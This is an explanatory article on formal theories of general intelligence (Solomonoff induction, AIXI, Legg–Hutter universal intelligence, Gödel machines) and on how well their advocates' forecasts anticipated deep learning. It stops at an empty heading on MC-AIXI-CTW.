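# How well theory-first expectations about general AI anticipated the deep learning era

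## What was the formal theory of general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, means a machine that can handle the wide range of problems people can, unlike a program built for one job such as chess. For most of the field's history, researchers worked toward it without agreeing on what intelligence is. In the 2000s, a small group around IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, offered a mathematical definition. Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI. His doctoral student Shane Legg worked with him on a measure of intelligence based on AIXI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-rewriting program called the Gödel machine. Hutter and Legg built directly on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s.

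On the theory-first view, general AI would come from approximating or building from a formal account of this kind. Deep learning, the rival tradition, trains large networks of simple units on data. It started without any definition of intelligence and produced the language models of the 2020s.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff asked how to predict the next symbol of a sequence when the process behind it is unknown. Any finite amount of data fits infinitely many explanations. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) gives the example of 1, 3, 5, 7, which continues with 9 if the sequence is the odd numbers, but with 33 if the formula is 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4). Almost everyone prefers 9, in line with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. An older principle, from Epicurus, is to keep every explanation that the data allow. Solomonoff induction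 combines these principles by keeping every computable explanation that fits the data and giving the shorter ones more weight.

To make "shorter" exact, Solomonoff took explanations to be programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program at all. A program is a string of bits. Imagine writing one by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of hitting on one particular program of length ℓ is 2 to the minus ℓ, because every further bit halves it. The prior weight of a string x, meaning its weight before any data come in, is the total chance that a random program prints something beginning with x:

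$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the chosen universal machine (the "reference machine") and p runs over all programs whose output begins with x. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Legg compares a one-line program that prints 1 for ever with a program that prints the digits of π, which would be at least ten times as long. The sequence of ones therefore starts with an enormously larger weight.

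As a toy example, suppose only three programs exist, with lengths of 3, 4 and 6 bits (real ones would be far longer), and the data begin 1, 1.

| Program | Output | Length | Prior weight | Share before data | Share after 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 1 1 … | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/13 (61.5%) | 8/9 (88.9%) |
| B | 1 0 1 0 1 0 … | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4/13 (30.8%) | 0 |
| C | 1 1 0 1 1 0 … | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/13 (7.7%) | 1/9 (11.1%) |

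All three programs print 1 first, so the first symbol leaves their weights unchanged. The second symbol is 1, but B prints 0, so B's weight drops to zero. A and C keep their weights of 1/8 and 1/64, which are now 8/9 and 1/9 of the remaining total. For the third symbol, A prints 1 and C prints 0, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 8/9. If the symbol is 0 instead, A is eliminated too, and C, the longest of the three, holds all the remaining weight. The predictor learns only by eliminating programs, so the ratio between A and C stays at 8 to 1 as long as both fit the data.

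Many processes involve chance, and a hypothesis about such a process loses weight gradually. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Legg gives the example of a coin that may be double-headed, double-tailed or fair, with equal priors. After four heads in a row, the double-headed hypothesis has a probability of 16/17 and the fair one 1/17, and the chance of another head is 33/34. A statistician who uses Bayes' rule ordinarily has to choose the prior, and critics have long objected that the choice is arbitrary. In Solomonoff's scheme, program length determines the prior once somebody has chosen the reference machine.

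In 1978 Solomonoff proved how well this works. Suppose that some computable probability distribution μ generates the data. At each step t, take the difference between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true one, square it, and call its expected value S. Then the total over an infinite sequence has a ceiling:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For a source that 1,000 bits can describe, the squared errors add up to at most about 347 over all time. An infinite sum can stay below a fixed number only if its terms shrink toward zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. The bound holds because the mixture of explanations includes μ itself, with weight 2 to the minus K(μ), so the predictor always gives any stretch of data at least that fraction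 of the probability μ gives it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) extended the result from probabilities to the losses that follow from acting on predictions, and concluded that, "ignoring computational issues, the problem of sequence prediction has been solved".

The guarantee is weak when data are scarce. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the theorem does not rule out m mistakes in the first m predictions, as Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The guarantee also depends on the choice of reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translating program, so changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for any sequence by at most a constant. This is tolerable for prediction if the constant is small relative to the amount of data.

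### AIXI

A predictor only watches. A chess player also has to move, and a good forecast of the opponent's replies does not by itself pick the move. Hutter's step was to join Solomonoff's predictor to decision theory. His setting is that of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. In each cycle k the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. If the agent had the environment's true rule, decision theory would already settle what to do: search through all possible futures for the action with the highest expected reward. In the interesting cases nobody has the rule. Hutter put in its place a mixture of all computable environments, with Solomonoff's weights. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

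$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. q is a program that might be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly this series of observations and rewards, including those the agent has already received. Each program has weight 2 to the minus its length. This has the same structure as the toy table, with possible worlds as the rows.

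The square bracket contains the goal, which is the sum of all rewards from the present cycle k to the last cycle m of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums to its left represent the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum picks the best action given what has come back so far. They have to alternate because a later choice can depend on observations the agent will have made by then. Hutter likens this to a game program alternating between its own best move and the opponent's. The "arg max" at the far left returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes it, receives a new observation and reward, and computes the whole expression again.

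*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a playground slide to show why looking ahead matters. An agent at the foot of the slide gets a small reward for resting there. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle. An agent that maximises only its next reward rests for ever, while one that adds up its next two rewards climbs, and AIXI adds up all its future rewards.

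AIXI's equation contains no term for language, memory, vision or logic. Hutter held that such abilities would emerge wherever they helped AIXI collect reward, and that the programs that still fit its history would serve as its knowledge of the world. He supported some of these claims with proofs, but wrote in 2012 that most of them were still to be addressed. He called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and said in the same passage that it was more a definition than an algorithm.

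### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter then turned the construction around and asked how to score an arbitrary agent. They went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to a single idea, that intelligence is how well an agent reaches its goals across many different kinds of environment. Legg and Hutter formalise it this way:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

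The agent is π, and V is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. E contains every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1. This limit keeps the sum finite without requiring a choice about how much distant rewards are worth. The factor 2 to the minus K(μ) applies Occam's razor again by giving the most weight to performance in simple environments. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, which can differ considerably from its difficulty. For example, a world with intricate rules is complex but easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

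The measure's rankings are partly what one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue. Giving it a longer memory or having it look further ahead raises its score. AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure was derived from AIXI's equations. The paper gives no score for humans, whose brains are rather specialised for data from human senses.

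### What the optimality theorems established

Solomonoff's strong guarantee for predictors does not extend to agents, as Hutter said from early on. A wrong prediction adds one error without changing the future data, but a wrong action can be irreversible. Legg retells Hutter's example of an environment with two unmarked doors, where one leads to plentiful reward forever, the other leads to none, and the agent can't go back. No general agent can do well both in this environment and in one where the doors are swapped.

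Learning can also be slow where mistakes are harmless. In another of Legg's examples, one of N buttons gives a reward and the rest do nothing. Specifying the right button takes about log₂ N bits, but finding it takes a number of tries proportional to N. With a thousand buttons, the complexity is about ten bits and the search takes about five hundred tries on average. The number of mistakes can therefore grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment, whereas the bound for prediction grows only linearly.

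The results Hutter did prove about AIXI are weaker. The first is Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Other agents can still beat AIXI in the environments people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. A purpose-built driving system would do worse than AIXI in worlds that have nothing to do with driving, but nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts with no knowledge of roads. Legg adds that the theorem is compatible with all general agents performing poorly.

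Hutter proved a stronger result about long-run performance. If some agent in a class of environments comes to do as well, after enough experience, as an agent that had the true rule from the start, then a version of AIXI whose mixture covers just that class will also do so. The theorem does not guarantee how quickly this happens, which Legg regarded as a significant weakness of the theory.

Later work removed most of the first theorem's significance. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that if the class of environments contains everything computable, then every policy is Pareto optimal, including always taking the same action. The class is so large that, for any two agents that behave differently, it includes environments that favour either one. They also showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. Some machines yield a prior that puts great weight on an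 environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from a fixed routine. AIXI with that prior follows the routine as long as it expects even a little reward from it, so it never learns whether departing would really end its rewards. By the same construction, AIXI can score close to the minimum on a universal intelligence measure that uses a different machine from its own. Leike and Hutter therefore called AIXI "a relative theory", while allowing that it might still serve as a gold standard. Adding a drive to explore alleviates the problem, though the resulting agent is no longer plain AIXI.

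### Why no computer can run the ideal

Solomonoff induction requires finding all the programs that reproduce the data, which would mean running every program and checking its output. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell the two apart. A very short program that reproduces the data may therefore still be running when the predictor has to answer. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, and AIXI and the intelligence measure inherit it.

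There are degrees of uncomputability, and limit computability is the highest at which an ordinary computer can still approximate the answer. A program for a limit-computable quantity produces a series of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though it gives no indication that they have settled. One could stop the program at any time and use its latest answer. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI in its usual form with an unlimited horizon is not. One reason is that two actions can have exactly equal value, and establishing that they are equal can require endless computation, even though it does not matter which the agent takes. The other is that the standard formula for value over an unlimited future counts only the cases in which the agent survives forever. Rewriting the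 formula and requiring the agent only to come within a small margin of the best value makes the ideal limit-computable. Leike and Hutter thought this mattered beyond the technical result, and wrote that an ideal that is not limit-computable "would be useless to guide practical research".

Being able to approximate the theory in principle did not make it practical to run. Even if Kolmogorov complexity were known, the averages over all futures would be far too large to compute, so researchers who wanted working programs turned to simplified versions with time limits or random sampling.

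*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-rewriting program that an ordinary computer can run. The program combines an existing method for acting in the world, which may be mediocre, with a searcher for mathematical proofs. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that defines success and penalizes computing time. The searcher generates candidate rewrites paired with proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for something better, and from this Schmidhuber derived his theorem that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.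 The main limit comes from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some truths unprovable. The machine therefore has to pass over rewrites that would help if it cannot prove that they would. With limited time, it must also pass over those whose proofs take too long to find.

### Deep learning in plain words

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by its own parameters, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer takes those results as its inputs, and so on until the last layer produces the output. A new network's parameters are random, so its output is useless.

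Gradient descent is the usual way to improve a neural network. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches many times. Deep learning means training networks with many layers this way.

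Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The network receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The loss is the log loss, the average surprise in bits. The surprise is one bit for a piece that was given a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and zero for 1. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A log loss of three bits is a perplexity of 8, the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely options.

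The measure applies to any predictor that assigns probabilities, including Solomonoff's. In the toy case above, the penalty would have been 0.17 bits if the third symbol were a 1 and 3.17 bits if it were a 0. Solomonoff induction arrives at its probabilities by starting with every program and eliminating those that don't match the data. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network, and it has no comparably general theorem about how good the result will be.

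Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AIXI's equation can include those intentions only through the reward.

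## What did its advocates predict about the route to general AI?

The researchers closest to this theory made several claims about how general AI would arrive, and readers often conflate four of them: that intelligence has a simple definition, that builders would work down from it to practical programs, that theory and practice would converge, and that nobody could build general AI without understanding intelligence. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them, but that theory was still correct.

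Hutter, Legg and Schmidhuber wrote about definitions, approximations and convergence. The insistence on understanding came mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. His argument did not depend on approximating AIXI. The two programmes are easily confused because the institute followed AIXI with interest and listed a text of Hutter's among its core readings, as Legg noted in his 2008 thesis.

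### A simple definition of intelligence

Hutter made this claim most firmly, in his 2012 survey of the theory's first decade. He thought the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence was the key problem in AI and had held up progress. His precedent was Russell's paradox, a contradiction in early set theory that mathematicians removed by agreeing on formal axioms. He answered the objection that intelligence is too complicated to define by arguing that simple rules often have complicated results. For example, repeatedly squaring a complex number and adding a constant produces endlessly detailed fractals, and all the variety of chemistry follows from quantum electrodynamics, a compact theory of light and charged particles. Hutter granted that a model of human intelligence would probably be messy, but his claim was about ideal rational behaviour.

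Schmidhuber (2007) wrote in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* that AI textbooks had become more complex and less unified over the decades, and that the field seemed to need a new unifying view of intelligence. He thought the theory behind AIXI already provided one.

Others had long distrusted this hope. Patrick Winston of MIT, introducing Minsky's *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), wrote that a scientific education leads people to expect "a simple, compact explanation" of everything, intelligence included. He had in mind researchers who hoped that neural networks would supply this explanation and overtake programs that manipulate symbols, rather than formal theorists. Some who wanted a theory did not expect a short one. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem"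 of interdependent specialised processes. He arranged it in five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

Hutter believed that his theory would speed up progress across AI by giving the field rigorous foundations. That is a forecast about what researchers need, so it could be wrong even if his definition is perfect. The later success of neural networks could not refute the definition itself, because it doesn't specify which programs will work.

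### Working down from the definition

Hutter gave *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his long exposition of AIXI, the subtitle *A Mathematical Top→Down Approach*. According to the 2012 survey, a top-down researcher would start from a general principle and derive approximations that a computer can run. Most AI research was bottom-up in the survey's account, because researchers improved existing algorithms, invented new ones and gradually widened the range of problems their algorithms could handle.

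Hutter wanted to approximate AIXI the way chess programs approximate perfect play. A perfect chess program would follow every line of play to the end of the game, assuming the best move from each side. No computer can do this, so real programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning. They keep the structure of the perfect program but can't guarantee the best move. AIXI's equation already has the alternating structure of a game search.

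He did not predict that this would be enough. He wrote that "maybe" the top-down and bottom-up approaches would "meet in the middle" and produce practical, truly intelligent machines. Part of the progress would therefore come from people improving algorithms without a theoretical ideal to guide them. He also wrote that the rate of future progress was virtually impossible to predict.

Hutter compared the theory's status to that of superstring theory, which attempts to describe all of physics in a single framework. He considered each the most promising candidate for a grand unification of its field, though he acknowledged marked differences. Physicists can treat their many limited models as approximations to a deeper theory, and he proposed treating existing AI methods as approximations to AIXI, which would give researchers a more coherent view of their field. A theory can do that without being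 used to build anything. The survey similarly closes by describing AIXI as a "gold standard" that practical general-purpose programs should aim for, which gives builders a benchmark but leaves open how to reach it.

Hutter expected approximations of AIXI to achieve a great deal. A program that Joel Veness and colleagues had derived from AIXI could learn several small games from scratch, and Hutter called its results only the beginning. He suggested adding long-term memory and smarter planning. He thought a variant could feasibly learn hundreds of arcade games, and he proposed virtual worlds and then selected real-world problems as later tests. He thought such an agent would need a teacher and well-chosen training material, because it would start with essentially no knowledge of the world and would have to learn vision, language and movement.

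The survey also describes another route, compression, which has drawn less attention than AIXI. In 2006 Hutter had launched a contest for compressing text from Wikipedia. A compressor saves space by finding regularities, and a program that predicts the next symbol well can store it in few bits, so the size of the compressed text is closely tied to log loss. Hutter wrote that the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia should "understand" all human knowledge, and called compression a promising path to general AI. This was the closest of his proposals to what language model developers later did, although he presented it as a community project to approximate Kolmogorov complexity and did not connect it with neural networks.

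Hutter's student Legg was less hopeful about scaling the theory down. He stated in the abstract of his thesis that no such attempt had produced practical algorithms that the mainstream had adopted. He listed eight attempts, several of them by himself, Hutter or Schmidhuber, and judged that none came close to realizing the theory's power in practice. Elsewhere in the thesis he called the practical versions a "mere shadow" of the original. He wrote that the theory had so far served mainly as a tool for studying superintelligent machines mathematically.

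Legg devoted a chapter of proofs to whether this was a failure of ingenuity or a deeper limit. No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, because for any predictor there is a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite bit. Even if the task is restricted to sequences below some moderate complexity, a predictor that can learn all of them must itself be complex, and beyond a certain point Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents anyone from proving that a given program is such a predictor. Even a weak limit on the time needed to compute the sequences removes many of these difficulties. Legg concluded that researchers should aim to predict sequences that a computer can generate with limited resources, but how best to characterise those sequences was an open problem.

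Legg then suggested that a breakthrough was perhaps more likely from the opposite direction, with the algorithm coming first and the practical theory following from it. Somebody would discover an elegant and powerful algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequence. Researchers could then see which sequences it learns easily, and its structure would implicitly define a natural measure of complexity for machines with limited resources. Legg did not single out neural networks, though the description will remind readers today of language models. His thesis lists neural networks with Bayesian networks and reasoning engines among the techniques that might suddenly advance. He added that nobody could do much to estimate how likely a breakthrough was.

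The thesis also discusses two routes that do not start from AIXI. One is to simulate the brain. Legg was impressed that the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles vision, language and planning, has much the same six-layered structure throughout. In one experiment, researchers altered newborn ferrets so that the visual cortex received sound and the auditory cortex received sight, and each region learned to process its new input. If the whole neocortex uses one learning method, understanding that method might explain much of human intellect. Legg also reckoned that computers were getting close to the speed needed. About 10¹⁴ synapses signalling 100 times a second make 10¹⁶ operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed 10¹⁵.

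The other route is artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate agents and breeds from the best. Legg thought the theory could still be useful here, because the universal intelligence measure could inspire a test for choosing the best ones. Candidates would start with trivial pattern recognition and interaction problems, then face harder ones while still having to pass the easy ones. Legg warned that nobody knew how well this approach would work.

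By the end of 2009 he had shifted further. He was working with the neuroscientist Peter Dayan at University College London, and Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, reported that he had spent the year learning about the brain. He thought it looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, but the cortex remained hard to understand, and he expected little help from them on it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years. He named deep belief networks, many-layered neural networks that learn to generate data resembling their training data, and several other methods that model sequences or extract features from them.

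Legg also thought that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He had read that graphics cards made training large deep belief networks about a hundred times faster. The post does not mention AIXI. Legg still expected roughly human-level AI around 2025, and he co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year. His case complicates the claim that formal theorists overlooked neural networks. It also gives little support to working down from AIXI, because the reasons he gave for his new expectations came from the brain, machine learning and hardware.

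### Theory and practice would converge

Schmidhuber saw two convincing ways to do AI research. One was to build something that solves an interesting unsolved problem, such as beating the best human Go player, in which case "success will outshine any lack of theory". The other was to prove that a new algorithm is optimal for an important class of problems. He preferred proofs because theorems "are for eternity", while a heuristic, a method that works without a proof guaranteeing it, may be replaced by a better one within a year. He thought the most important recent event in AI was the start of its transition from heuristics to a formal science.

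Schmidhuber wrote that heuristics would continue to play an important role in many applications, wherever they outperformed the competition, though he is sometimes read as predicting that they would die out. His claim that heuristics don't last was about individual methods, each of which is replaced by the next. A field can progress rapidly through a series of short-lived methods, and he gave no argument that theorems would produce better programs than such a series.

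Schmidhuber was enthusiastic about neural networks as a practical approach. The provably optimal methods did not yet yield practical general problem solvers, he wrote, partly because they could require an enormous amount of initial computation. He considered recurrent neural networks among the most promising practical methods. These networks feed their internal state back into themselves and so carry information along a sequence. Early versions could not learn to use information from far back in a sequence. Long short-term memory, a design he had published with Sepp Hochreiter in 1997, overcame this limitation, and he called it the most powerful and practical recurrent design for many applications. He also expected the future of AI in general to depend on progress in processing sequences, which is what language models do.

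Schmidhuber liked recurrent networks because they can carry out any step-by-step computation that a personal computer can, so a setting of a network's parameters is in effect a program. He described gradient descent on such a network as a way to get a search direction in the space of algorithms, the same space that Solomonoff induction covers in full. This linked the practice of 2006 to the formal theory, but without the theory's guarantees.

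The other part of Schmidhuber's forecast concerned hardware. Computers were getting about a thousand times faster per euro each decade, and he credited this with much of the recent progress in practical AI. Better algorithms seemed less crucial to him. For example, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, was fast but ran what Schmidhuber called a fairly standard algorithm. Looking ahead to 2031, he expected many hard tasks to become easy "without even fundamentally changing the algorithms", a prediction that, read alone, could make him seem like an advocate of scaling.

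Schmidhuber believed that the theoretical and practical strands "are going to converge" and, with faster hardware, produce problem solvers that were not universal but were still rather general, and that exceeded most if not all humans in many domains of commercial interest. He called the prediction trivial because so many experts would agree with it. His description of the machines has held up well, and they arrived before the date he gave. But he did not say what form the convergence would take. Engineers might derive programs from the theorems, or theorists might explain programs that engineers had found by trial and error. Only the first would support the theory-first view, and the arrival of general problem solvers does not show which one happened.

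Schmidhuber also asked, without predicting it, whether practical variants of Gödel machines would start a runaway evolution of self-improving "superminds". The question comes at the end of a list of historical revolutions, from the first migration out of Africa to the World Wide Web, that seem to arrive at ever shorter intervals. Each interval is half the one before, and the series converges around 2040. The question belongs to the entry for 2030, which is an eighth of an 80-year lifetime before that and roughly a century after Gödel's 1931 paper. Schmidhuber advised readers to take the whole list with a grain of salt. He explained that he was born in 1963, so he had a personal interest in seeing the climax arrive by 2040 and might be picking out the patterns that suited him.

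### Nobody could build general AI without understanding it

Hutter, Legg and Schmidhuber do not make understanding a precondition for general AI in any of these passages. Legg wrote that a brain simulation could work without anyone knowing how the brain's higher-level behaviour arises, as long as its basic units and their connections were right. People usually associate the claim that understanding is necessary with Yudkowsky, and his posts give them some reason to.

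*Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a world in which people add by instinct, without knowing how. Their calculators work from tables of facts that experts have typed in, such as "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven", and fail on any sum outside the table. People have many plans for building better calculators, but nobody tries to discover what addition is. Some want to enter more facts, and others want a machine that reads natural language and collects facts from the Web. Another group is waiting for calculators as powerful as the human brain, which it expects on 27 April 2031 between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Someone else proposes neural networks, because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them".

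The moral is that the would-be builders lack a basic insight, and that clever workarounds for their ignorance will fail. Yudkowsky's supporting example from real AI concerns a burglar alarm. If it goes off, there was probably a burglar, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes a burglar much less likely. Researchers had devised dozens of special logics for this kind of reasoning, all of them awkward. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which represent the probable causes of events as a graph, then handled it in one compact scheme. Yudkowsky wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," and he expected general AI to need insights like Pearl's.

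The choice of addition weakens the parable as evidence. Readers know that addition has a short rule that solves every case, so the people in the story look foolish from the start, but whether intelligence has such a rule is the question in dispute. The proposals the parable mocks also look more reasonable now, since modern language models combine a neural network that nobody fully understands, a great deal of computing power and text from the Web. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a post on the LessWrong forum, concluded that the metaphor had produced a bad prediction. One reader replied that Yudkowsky's point was about which lines of research remove confusion, and that a language model's ability to add does not help anyone understand arithmetic. The reply is right about much of Yudkowsky's post, but it does not account for the sentence about ideas that won't work, or for his remark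 that the clever ideas somehow never do.

Yudkowsky's view of neural networks was more specific than his reputation suggests. In November 2008 he wrote about the supposed rivalry between neural networks and logic, and complained mostly about the marketing. Enthusiasts argued that neural networks were the answer because logical systems had failed to produce general AI, and he objected that a thousand failures of one method don't show that another will succeed. He acknowledged that backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent in neural networks, worked well on a wide class of problems. He also noted that neural networks had themselves been "failing" for thirty years, but immediately added that he didn't think this justified any conclusion. He said that traditional logical systems would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon, but made no such claim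 there about neural networks.

Three weeks later came Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), which recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Asked whether he was using them, Yudkowsky answered "emphatically not". If you don't know how your AI works, he told the man, that is bad, and even if you could build one that way you would have no grounds to expect a good outcome. He compared AI to flight, where a would-be builder needs a concept of aerodynamic lift and can't get far on the knowledge that birds somehow fly. (Readers have since brought up the Montgolfier brothers, who flew hot-air balloons while believing that the smoke lifted them.)

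The post then lists five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence: running the best neural network on a computer as powerful as the brain, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the Internet, programming in a huge number of common-sense facts, copying a brain part by part, and evolving an AI. Yudkowsky called the belief behind all five "not necessarily false". He wrote that copying the brain would eventually work, and that evolution would too, given enough computing power. He neither granted nor ruled out that the neural network plan could succeed, though his tone was scornful. He objected that people without insight have no right to be confident, just as alchemists had no right to expect gold from their recipes. He therefore considered and rejected the claim that nobody could build general AI without understanding it.

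Four days after that, in the same debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky listed his positions without arguing for them. His default scenario was that researchers "with shallow insights" would build an AI that improves itself haphazardly and becomes vastly more capable. He feared this outcome because he thought only deep insight could guarantee that the AI's values stayed fixed. He could not, then, also have believed that researchers without deep insight were bound to fail, which makes the list hard to reconcile with *Artificial Addition*. The list, written later, is the more careful text.

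He expected general AI to come mainly from insight, writing in the same list that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture is mostly about deep insights. He thought a well-designed mind would need less data and fewer computing operations than a human. It would begin with principles such as Bayes' rule and the habit of looking for causes, and it could start learning from a small group of programmers before moving on to a large store of electronic data. Hanson replied that "some systems can just be a mass of details", and that anyone counting on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI would need. He found the record so far discouraging. But Hanson did not predict pretraining either. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and thought an AI would have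 to inherit a large part of humanity's accumulated knowledge.

When LessWrong reran Yudkowsky's post in December 2012, neural networks were still far from general. A reader objected in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that nobody understood and that outperformed the alternatives. The reader thought it was fine to prefer research that leads to understanding, but said Yudkowsky was presenting a preference as a certainty. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still maintains that intelligence is intelligible in principle, but concedes that decades of research have shown it isn't easy to understand.

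## What happened when researchers approximated the theory directly?

Hutter made the first attempt himself with AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run. It considers only programs up to l bits long and stops each one after t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect, and in each cycle AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A useless program could win by outputting a huge estimate, so AIXItl begins by searching for proofs that particular programs never overestimate their reward, and it discards any program without such a proof. Hutter proved that no other agent with such a proof and within the same limits does better.

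AIXItl is impractical because its running time is of order t × 2^l per cycle. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and t is 1,000, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible strings, and one cycle takes about 1.3 × 10³³ steps. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 million years to choose a single action. A computer a thousand times faster could only handle programs ten bits longer in the same time. Hutter conceded in 2012 that AIXItl was still computationally intractable.

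Hutter also designed a method for solving any well-defined problem by searching for the fastest program that provably solves it. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber illustrated the method's weakness with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through n cities. If some program could solve this in n⁵ steps, Hutter's method would also need about n⁵ steps, plus a fixed number for the proof search. The fixed number becomes negligible with enough cities, but it is far too large for the problems people actually have. Schmidhuber said that in this sense a universal problem solver already exists but is impractical.

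### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Leonid Levin had found a more efficient way to search through programs in 1973. His method gives each program a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search finds it after roughly t × 2^l steps in total. The formula for AIXItl is the same product, but in Levin's search l is the length of the solution itself, and the search stops once it finds it. Finding a 20-bit solution takes about a million times as long as running it, which is practical if the program is quick.

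Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, from the early 2000s, applied Levin's universal search to a series of problems. It stores the programs that solved earlier problems and spends part of its time testing new programs that call, copy or edit them. It spends the rest searching from scratch, which limits the time wasted when the old solutions don't help.

Schmidhuber's best-known experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. He first had the system learn to write n ones followed by n twos, for any n. After a few days of search on a personal computer, the system found a program that reused part of that solution and solved the puzzle for up to 30 disks. Hutter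 called the system the first practical implementation of universal search, and said it had also solved problems in robot behaviour.

The puzzle suits this kind of search unusually well. A rule of a few instructions generates a billion moves: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then move the others back on top. Schmidhuber also supplied a programming language with instructions for defining and calling functions, which makes such rules short. There is no known program of a few dozen bits, in any language, that recognises a face, and each additional bit doubles the search.

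### MC-AIXI-CTW

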